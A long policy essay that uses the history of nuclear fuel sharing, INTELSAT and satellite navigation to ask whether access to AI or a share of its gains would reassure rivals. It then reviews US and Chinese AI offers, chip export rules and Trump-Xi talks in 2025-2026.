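Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs about 90%. The same enrichment plant can make both, and reaching 5% takes about 70% of the work of reaching 90%. Buying fuel gives a country access to nuclear energy, but owning an enrichment plant gives it control over its fuel supply and also brings it much closer to being able to make a bomb. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be separated chemically.

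In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. He pointed out that the plan could start without worldwide inspection, the issue that had contributed to the failure of the 1946 talks, and he hoped it would begin to shrink the great powers' stockpiles.

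The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became a large bank of bomb material. Suppliers mostly dealt directly with their customers, and by autumn 1956 Washington had negotiated agreements with 39 countries. Gerard Smith, an American official who worked on the plan, later recalled the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objecting that the plan would spread bomb material around the world.

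Moscow took greater risks with its own ally. In 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to go with it, then withdrew the offer in June 1959. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a bomb in October 1964. China's nuclear ambition predated the promise, since it had started work in 1955, but the withdrawal taught Beijing early that relying on a stronger state's technology was risky.

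Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several could have built bombs within a decade. Stafford and Trager describe how the superpowers then added Article IV, under which all members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

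Suppliers delivered much of this help, though never as much as some members thought Article IV required. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager credit the offer of civilian technology with some of this restraint, for instance in Egypt and Ukraine. They acknowledge the historian Swango's dissenting view that the United States did not regard the treaty as a trade and kept helping some countries that stayed outside it.

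Statistical studies have also found mixed results. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, while countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither finding establishes cause, because a government that wants a bomb has extra reason to ask for reactors, and one that has already decided against a bomb gives up little by signing the treaty.

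South Korea shows how access could restrain a country. In the mid-1970s it was secretly working towards a bomb and planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. Washington threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and put the military alliance in doubt, and Seoul dropped the purchase in 1976. The threat to the alliance probably mattered more than the threat to the reactor, and a rival state would have no alliance to lose.

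### India's test in 1974

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but the agreements allowed for very little checking. Both suppliers delivered, and the reactor ran from 1960 until 2010.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India and the United States had disagreed for years over what "peaceful" covered. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable sent that day, records that Washington had told India in 1970 that it would not regard any nuclear explosive as a peaceful use. India did not accept this reading. Schneider found no "dissimulation" in Indian officials' public statements.

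A State Department assessment from February 1972, included in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), listed the risk of losing foreign help among India's reasons not to test a nuclear device. It also suggested that the strongest reason to test might be the status of a nuclear power, which no supply of reactors or fuel could have offered India. The American embassy had concluded a month earlier that outside pressure would achieve nothing.

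India's punishment was also weak. Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union stepped in. Other suppliers tightened their export rules, but in 2008 they exempted India from the main restriction, even though it had kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A leader that threatens to cut off access has much less leverage when another supplier is willing to replace it. An AI rival with strong domestic developers would be in a better position to withstand a cutoff than India was.

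### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif, a company France set up with foreign partners in 1973, more closely resembled the AI projects in which several states would own shares. It built one enrichment plant, in France, to supply its partners with fuel. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah of Iran lent $1 billion towards the plant in 1974 and acquired the right to buy 10% of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. The plant operated under French law, and only France had access to the technology.

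Iran never received any fuel, but both sides were partly responsible. After the revolution of 1979, the new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the contract and stopped paying. It then spent more than a decade trying to recover the loan. In July 1991, with a settlement almost ready to sign, the Iranian foreign minister asked for enriched uranium as well, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran got $1.6 billion back at the end of 1991.

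Iran also kept its shares. It owned 40% of a holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif, an indirect stake of 10%. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that this stake gave Iran no access to technology and no right to uranium, and that France was blocking its dividend under United Nations sanctions. Under Bostrom's plan, dividends from a Chinese stake in an American AI company could be blocked in the same way.

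Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that the country must make its own fuel. But Iran later told the IAEA that it had decided to start a programme to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 1985, six years before France refused to deliver. The refusal may have hardened Iranian opinion, and it gave the government a good public argument, but it cannot have been the original cause of the programme.

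Later offers met the same resistance. In the mid-2000s Russia proposed a joint enrichment company on Russian soil, and Iran sent mixed signals before it went on enriching at home. TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt* reports the American envoy Steve Witkoff's statement that Iran rejected such an offer in early 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, so Witkoff had reason to make Iran look unreasonable. But his claim that Iran refused to stop enriching is consistent with Sputnik's *US Allegedly Offered Fuel Swap For Iranian Halt On Uranium Enrichment* (2026), which quotes an Iranian official as saying days earlier that enrichment would continue, although its level was open to negotiation.

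Belgium, Italy and Spain had also bought into Eurodif without getting the technology. They had the same kind of contract as Iran, but they received their fuel, and none of them went on to build its own enrichment plant.

### Fuel reserves for emergencies

Since 2010 several governments have tried to make the supply of fuel more dependable by storing some for emergencies.

- Russia filled a 120-tonne store at Angarsk in Siberia, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010). A country that meets its non-proliferation obligations but cannot buy fuel for political reasons can ask the IAEA to release some.
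- The United States diluted 17.4 tonnes of surplus bomb-grade uranium and kept about 230 tonnes of the resulting fuel, by the figures in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States announces details of the American Assured Fuel Supply* (2011). A foreign buyer has to go through an American company and would apparently need American consent for what it does with the used fuel.
- The IAEA owns a bank of 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan, open since December 2019. That is about one full load for a large reactor.

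Hardly anyone has asked for the shared fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024) records a single application to the American reserve, which the applicant withdrew. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the plant that houses the IAEA's bank as saying that nobody has requested any of the bank's fuel.

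Fuel reserves can be useful as insurance even if they are never used, and the Department of Energy notes that supply has never completely broken down. They should be judged by whether they persuaded any country to give up enrichment, and there is little sign that they did. The United Arab Emirates gave it up in a 2009 agreement with Washington, before any of the reserves opened. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's bank, now plans a separate national reserve for its "exclusive use".

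The entry conditions explain part of this. The American reserve is for countries with "good nonproliferation credentials" (Federal Register, 2011), and applicants must say whether they have unresolved issues with the IAEA. Countries in good standing can nearly always buy fuel on the market, while a country under suspicion might need the reserve but would probably not qualify. A reserve of computing power for AI would do little to reassure a rival if the leading state or its friends could decide that the rival had broken the rules.

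### INTELSAT and Intersputnik

The INTELSAT satellite network, on which Forethought modelled its AI project, dates from 1964. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that included the Soviet Union, could join. Countries invested in proportion to their expected use of the network and voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, started with 61% of the votes, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the remaining 8.5%.

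Major decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Nothing could pass without the Americans, but they needed some European votes for major decisions, because Canada, Japan and Australia together fell 4 points short. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% in total, with existing members' shares shrinking in proportion. That left Comsat with at least 0.83 × 61% = 50.6%, still a majority.

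The founders renegotiated these terms, as they had agreed to do. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Major decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. The second route let the other members overrule the United States if nearly all of them agreed. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s and a fifth by the late 1990s. An international staff took over management from Comsat.

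This is the best example in the three fields of a leading state giving up control on schedule. The United States also delivered the service, and the network covered the globe by 1969. But the Pentagon had broken off talks about using Comsat's satellites in 1964 and built its own, so the United States never gave other countries a vote over its military communications. Sharing control of an AI system that a government also wanted for its armed forces would be much harder.

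America's allies used INTELSAT heavily but still sought their own systems. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite, Washington insisted that they not use the satellite commercially. The dispute strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. European and Arab countries also founded regional satellite organisations in the 1970s. Co-owning INTELSAT did not give these countries control over launches, and their industry ministries wanted the work for domestic firms.

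The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, which an American company managed. The Soviets made few international calls, so they would have had only a percent or two of the votes. In 1968 they proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, and nine socialist countries signed the agreement in 1971. Each member had one vote, however much it paid. This equality was partly symbolic, because the members at first relied on Soviet satellites.

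Soviet officials were willing to use INTELSAT for particular purposes. In 1971 the superpowers agreed to route their emergency hotline through both an INTELSAT satellite and Soviet ones, so that neither depended on the other's system. The Soviet Union joined INTELSAT only in 1991, after the Cold War.

### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast timed signals that receivers use to calculate their position. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilian aircraft free use of the system once it was ready. Later administrations extended the promise to everyone, and the United States has kept it for decades.

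The free GPS signal was at first deliberately less accurate than the military one. From 1990 the Pentagon added errors that could put a civilian receiver off by up to about 100 metres, a practice called selective availability. It switched the errors off during the Gulf War because its own troops were short of military receivers and were using civilian ones. The US Coast Guard also broadcast corrections that largely cancelled the errors near the coast. President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, and in 2007 the government announced that future satellites would not be able to add the errors. American forces can still jam the civilian signal in a given region.

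Removing the feature from the satellites was the kind of built-in commitment that the designers of AI guarantees hope for. It did not persuade the European Union to stop work on its own system, Galileo, which governments had approved in 2002 over American objections. European leaders disliked depending on a foreign military for civil aviation and for their own operations, even though they did not expect an attack from Washington, and they wanted the industry in Europe. In 2004 the two sides agreed to adjust Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam it in a war zone without jamming themselves. Galileo began service in 2016. When it failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their phones switched to other systems, including GPS.

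Britain, by contrast, gave up on building its own system. After it voted to leave the European Union, it lost its role in Galileo's encrypted service for governments. It announced plans for a British system but abandoned them in 2020 because of the cost. It could manage without the Galileo service because, as a US ally, it still had GPS.

China started its BeiDou programme in 1994 and launched its first satellites in 2000. The programme was already under way before China's 1996 missile tests near Taiwan, during which the United States supposedly cut off GPS. That cutoff is a popular explanation for BeiDou, but it rests on a retired officer's unconfirmed claim. China's experience with Galileo is more informative. China joined in 2003 and pledged €200 million, but the European Union kept it out of the encrypted service and gave it little say in decisions. By 2006 China had announced that BeiDou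 would cover the whole world, and it finished the global system in 2020.

In that case China, a rival, did accept part-ownership of a European project, and left when it found that paying gave it no control. China may also have joined partly to learn the technology, which would explain Europe's caution.

Russia's system, GLONASS, had its first launch in 1982, before Reagan's offer. After the Soviet collapse it shrank to fewer than ten working satellites. Russia had free access to GPS throughout and was desperately short of money, yet it rebuilt the full set of 24 by 2011.

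### Results by receiver

| Service and receiver | Relation to the giver | Could the giver withdraw it? | Did the receiver seek its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear help, most treaty members | Allies and neutrals | Yes, fuel and parts | Few sought bombs |
| CIRUS, India | Neutral | No, once built | Yes, a bomb |
| Eurodif: Belgium, Italy, Spain | Allies | Yes | No |
| Eurodif: Iran | Ally, then adversary | Yes | Yes, enrichment |
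| INTELSAT: Western Europe | Allies | Not easily, as co-owners | Yes, satellites and rockets |
| INTELSAT: Soviet Union | Rival | Did not join until 1991 | Yes, Intersputnik |
| GPS: European Union | Ally | Yes | Yes, Galileo |
| GPS: Japan | Ally | Yes | Only satellites that supplement GPS |
| GPS: China | Rival | Yes | Yes, BeiDou |

Both rivals in the table built their own systems, as did Iran once it had become an adversary. That fits the sceptics' view, but China and the Soviet Union were also large states that could afford to build them, which weakens the evidence. The European Union built Galileo without fearing attack, so a rival's decision to build does not prove that it was afraid. Prestige and jobs are enough to explain some of these programmes.

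Whether two countries were friends predicts reliance on a shared service better than whether the giver could withdraw it. Belgium, Italy and Spain were comfortable relying on nuclear fuel that France could have cut off. Help that the giver could not take back carried a different risk, that the recipient would use it to make weapons. India used such help to produce the plutonium for its bomb.

Access did reduce the demand for control in one setting, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where most members accepted nuclear help and did not build bombs. They had promised not to in exchange for the help, inspectors checked them, and many had an American or Soviet guarantee of protection. GPS came with no such conditions. A state leading in AI that wants a rival to stop its own programme would have to ask for that explicitly and be able to verify it, and it would still have no protection to offer that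 the rival would trust.

### Where AI differs

Navigation and satellite links could not have given the United States a decisive strategic advantage. China could use GPS for twenty years while it built BeiDou because its nuclear weapons did not depend on either system. A state that expected AI to defeat its deterrent would have much stronger reasons to want control of the technology, so these cases probably understate how hard a rival would push for it.

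China also lost little by being late. Its navigation system was completed a quarter of a century after GPS and works about as well, because a lead in satellite navigation does not help a country extend it. But if AI speeds up AI research, a country that relies on another's AI for twenty years may never catch up.

Access to GPS is also more private and easier to give than access to AI. A satellite broadcasts to everyone at no extra cost, and its operator can't tell who is receiving the signal. A company that offers remote use of an AI model has to use computing power for each answer, and it can monitor its customers or cut them off. Nuclear fuel is more like AI in that suppliers have to ration it. But inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, whereas the same AI model may help one user design a medicine and another break into a power grid.

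Cost may have the opposite effect. By 2020 Galileo had cost about €10 billion, which a group of rich countries could easily afford. Training and running the most capable AI costs far more, so fewer countries will be able to choose control. Many may settle for access, as most countries did with nuclear fuel, though China is unlikely to do so.

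## What China and other governments ask for and are offered

In 2025 and 2026 the American and Chinese governments made many offers about AI to other countries, and a few to each other. A government that mainly wants access should buy or rent the best systems it can get. One that wants independence should pay extra to build its own even when it could buy, and one that wants a say should press for institutions in which it has votes. Speeches are weak evidence of which of these a government wants, because asking is easy. How it has used the access it had is better evidence.

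### What Chinese officials ask for

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points include more data centres and computing power, open-source communities, common technical standards and help for developing countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, the organization would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

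A year later, on 16 July 2026, governments signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States did not sign.

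Xinhua describes an independent body based in Shanghai that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no voting rules, budget or power to compel members, so its description doesn't show how much influence a small member would have. INTELSAT's founders, by contrast, set each partner's share of the votes before they launched a satellite.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the day after the signing, Xi (2026) called for open source and sharing, and for AI that stays under human control. He also asked other countries to oppose overstretching the concept of national security, a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes his warning that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

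In September, at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the members and a shared cloud platform. He also asked for "consensus-based" rules, according to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*. On the same day his minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that opposed letting one country monopolise AI.

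The clearest statement of what Beijing wants is *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, an article by Chen Zhimin (陈, 2026) in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Chen wrote that China had put three rights on the world's agenda: the right to develop AI, the right to use it and the right to benefit from it. Profit-sharing would satisfy only the third, and an access guarantee would satisfy the second and third. Neither would give a country the right to develop AI, which export controls restrict and which a rival would have to give up in most of the bargains described earlier.

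Chinese officials have also shown little interest in stopping AI development in exchange for benefits. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper governance, according to Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*. He did not accept a slowdown or say what China would want in return for one.

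*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies think AI is still far from rapidly improving itself, because they have less computing power and progress more slowly. The companies want to narrow the gap with American models, and policymakers care more about secure supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. A government with that outlook would see an offer of payment to pause AI development as an invitation to stay behind.

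The official tone had darkened by November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in *Qiushi*, the party's main journal of theory, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and recommends that governments first build trust through small projects on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The article does not propose limiting training runs or dividing the gains between the two leading countries.

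None of these texts says that China fears subjugation by an American superintelligence. That is only weak evidence that it has no such fear, since a government has good reason not to reveal its vulnerability. Chan reports that China is "very worried" that the United States could use AI to improve cyber and military weapons aimed at it.

### Who held back the H200 chips

Since late 2025 China has had a legal way to buy good American chips. In December Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case in January 2026. It required independent testing and capped Chinese sales at half the number sold in the United States.

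Few chips followed. In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had a reason to blame Beijing, because low sales help the administration to answer critics who think the licences strengthen China. But other evidence points the same way:

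- In January Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s in, and that the government had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing later approved some purchases, with conditions.
- In February Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small quantities and that it did not know whether China would admit them.
- In August Nvidia's sales forecast still assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres.

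The US government capped shipments and was slow to issue the first licences. After that, the Chinese government seems to have done the most to keep shipments far below what the rules allowed.

The history of the H20, an earlier and weaker Nvidia chip, suggests why. Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Within weeks Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip, which the company denied, and were discouraging purchases. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark had offended Chinese leaders. The dependence he described is what a recipient of shared technology has most reason to avoid.

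China's chip drive is also older than the controls. China set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips, much as it began BeiDou before anyone had threatened to cut off GPS. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that Xi urged a "whole-of-nation" effort in January 2026. Telepolis' *Tego się już nie zatrzyma. Chiny mówią, że to epokowy przełom*, a Polish report from the same month, found that the easing of restrictions on H200s had changed little and that Chinese authorities openly kept their distance from foreign supplies. Independence would mean relying on weaker chips if Bessent is right that Chinese ones are "probably many years behind".

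A less political explanation for the low orders is that Chinese companies could get better chips. Data centres in South-East Asia have rented them computing power on American chips since 2022. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and which Washington does not let China buy. If he is right, those companies had little reason to order the H200.

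Chinese companies wanted access to advanced chips badly enough to go abroad for it, and Beijing tolerated this while discouraging purchases of the H200, which would have competed with domestic chip makers. The H200 was also second-rate, cost money and came from a seller that had blocked a similar chip months earlier. Beijing might respond differently to an offer of the best chips on terms it trusted, but nobody has made one.

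### What Washington offers, and to whom

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 states the American aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An executive order issued the same day set up a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies assemble packages of chips, models, security and applications, and the government uses loans and diplomacy to help sell them. The order's stated purposes are to extend American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

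Friendly countries get access under this programme, but they pay for it, and the profits go to American companies. The programme is meant to outcompete China. No official American text of these two years offers a rival a share of the gains from AI. The closest is the H200 licence, under which China would pay the United States.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted rented computing power, in a rule that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes in detail. Chip exporters now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies from China, or from about 20 other restricted countries, more computing power than roughly 750 H200 chips provide, at one site or across linked sites. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 comparable chips to train the model that made it widely known in late 2024, so 750 are enough to run models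 for customers but few for training a leading one. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

If the Institute for Progress is right, about a quarter of China's AI computing power now depends largely on decisions in Washington. This is strong evidence for Chinese officials who had argued for home-made chips. The rule also appeared just as Trump set out to meet Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that he often announces or threatens technology measures before such meetings. That may help in bargaining, but it makes any promise of lasting access harder to believe.

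The administration has not renounced dominance either. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen three days later, Trump said that the United States was proud to be "the world leader in superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

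Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks an AI dialogue. Officials had still not settled the channel's details when the leaders met in November, according to a Brazilian report, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

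Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, found no mention of the agreement in written statements from the talks. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more kinds of military action, but neither government has defined "major".

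Such a rule could help prevent an accidental war. It does much less to ease the fear of domination, because it does not limit what a human commander may do with AI's help. A president could use AI to find every Chinese missile submarine and then personally order the attack without breaking the rule.

None of the published accounts of the two meetings mentions an offer by either side to share the gains from AI. The leaders did bargain over ordinary trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. The tariff cuts cover non-strategic goods such as farm produce, which roughly matches Qing Yuan's recommendation to start with what is easy. On AI, the talks covered shared dangers, which neither side has to give up a lead to address, but not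 the division of the gains or the balance of power.

### Governments outside the contest

Most countries will never build the most capable AI systems, and they have more to gain from sharing than China does, but some of their advocates distrust it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the United States and China are likely to use shared benefits to win influence, as they do with foreign aid. Other governments would then have to pick a supplier and come to depend on it. They think the effect could be stronger than with aid, because fewer middle-sized countries can supply AI as an alternative.

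Wiaterek and Snoeij also point to earlier disappointments in global health. Poorer countries have handed over genetic material for research under agreements that promised them a return, but they have usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those developed against pandemics. Wiaterek and Snoeij want countries with bargaining power to set terms. India, for example, is a huge open market and OpenAI's second largest, so it could demand the means to build advanced systems at home as well as access to foreign ones. Wiaterek and Snoeij's article is a proposal for research and does not show that AI sharing has yet harmed anyone.

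Authors in China make a similar case but blame the West. An academic article reprinted by the Hong Kong news site 香港01 as *西方敘事下 南南合作是全球南方訴求實現機制* (2026) argues that Western countries write the rules of AI and leave developing countries to adapt to them. In its introduction, the site argues that having no part in making the rules may be more dangerous for a country than lacking chips or models. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries account for 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture investment. These are Chinese accounts of what developing countries want, and they suit Beijing, which offers those countries a seat in an organisation based in Shanghai.

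The actions of these governments suggest that many would rather not choose between China and the United States. Indonesia and Brazil both signed the Shanghai agreement while buying American chips. The November rule then listed them, along with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as countries whose companies need American licences for advanced chips, because of the risk that the chips will reach China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report what they do, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Indonesia more easily than an Indonesian company can. Indonesians would still get the service, but from machines that an American company owns.

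Rivalry gives such countries some leverage, since each power has a reason to outbid the other. But the five countries lost easy access to chips because of a dispute between two others, though no one had complained about how they used AI. For them, independence and a say in decisions are protection against losing access this way, and they can want both without fearing conquest.

### China's own pledges, seen from Washington

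China is behind in the AI race, and its offers to these countries are benefit-sharing pledges. Beijing has opened AI cooperation centres for BRICS, South-East Asia and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc, and Chen Zhimin writes that it plans others for the Arab League, the African Union and Latin America. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models. Anyone can download one of them, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026).

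Americans can also use the weights of China's open models for free, and China cannot recall them, so the offer is credible. Washington is still worried, which suggests that generous, irrevocable access is not enough to reassure a rival.

In July 2024 the United States supported a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, according to Global Times' *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation*. Two years later, Bessent described Chinese models as dangerous tools of cyberattack. The export programme exists partly to keep other countries from relying on such models. Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models, and that a source at a leading Chinese laboratory said developers there feared a ban.

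| What was on offer | From | Could the giver withdraw it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 chips under licence | Washington | Yes, future sales | Beijing discouraged purchases |
| Rented computing power abroad | Private data centres | Yes, under American rules | Chinese companies rented heavily |
| Open model weights | Chinese companies | No, once downloaded | American officials discussed restrictions |
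| Membership of the Shanghai organisation | Beijing and the other founders | Unclear | At least 34 countries signed, without the United States |

This is an imperfect test of whether sharing reassures rivals. American companies already have better models, so Chinese weights are worth less to the United States than American weights would be to China. The US government also does not expect China to subordinate it soon, so it has less fear for sharing to relieve. It objects to possible hidden flaws in a rival's software, misuse by hackers and the influence that China gains in other countries. Some of these objections would also apply if the United States shared its models with China.

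China may also reduce its offer. *Си ја гледа Кина како лидер на новиот глобален поредок*, a Macedonian report by Meta.mk on Xi's July speech, cites Reuters as reporting that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. This would resemble the outcome in Stafford and Trager's model, where a state with a large enough lead stops sharing, though China is not in the lead and its stated worry is security. If Beijing imposes limits, it will withhold the models that Washington would have most reason to value.
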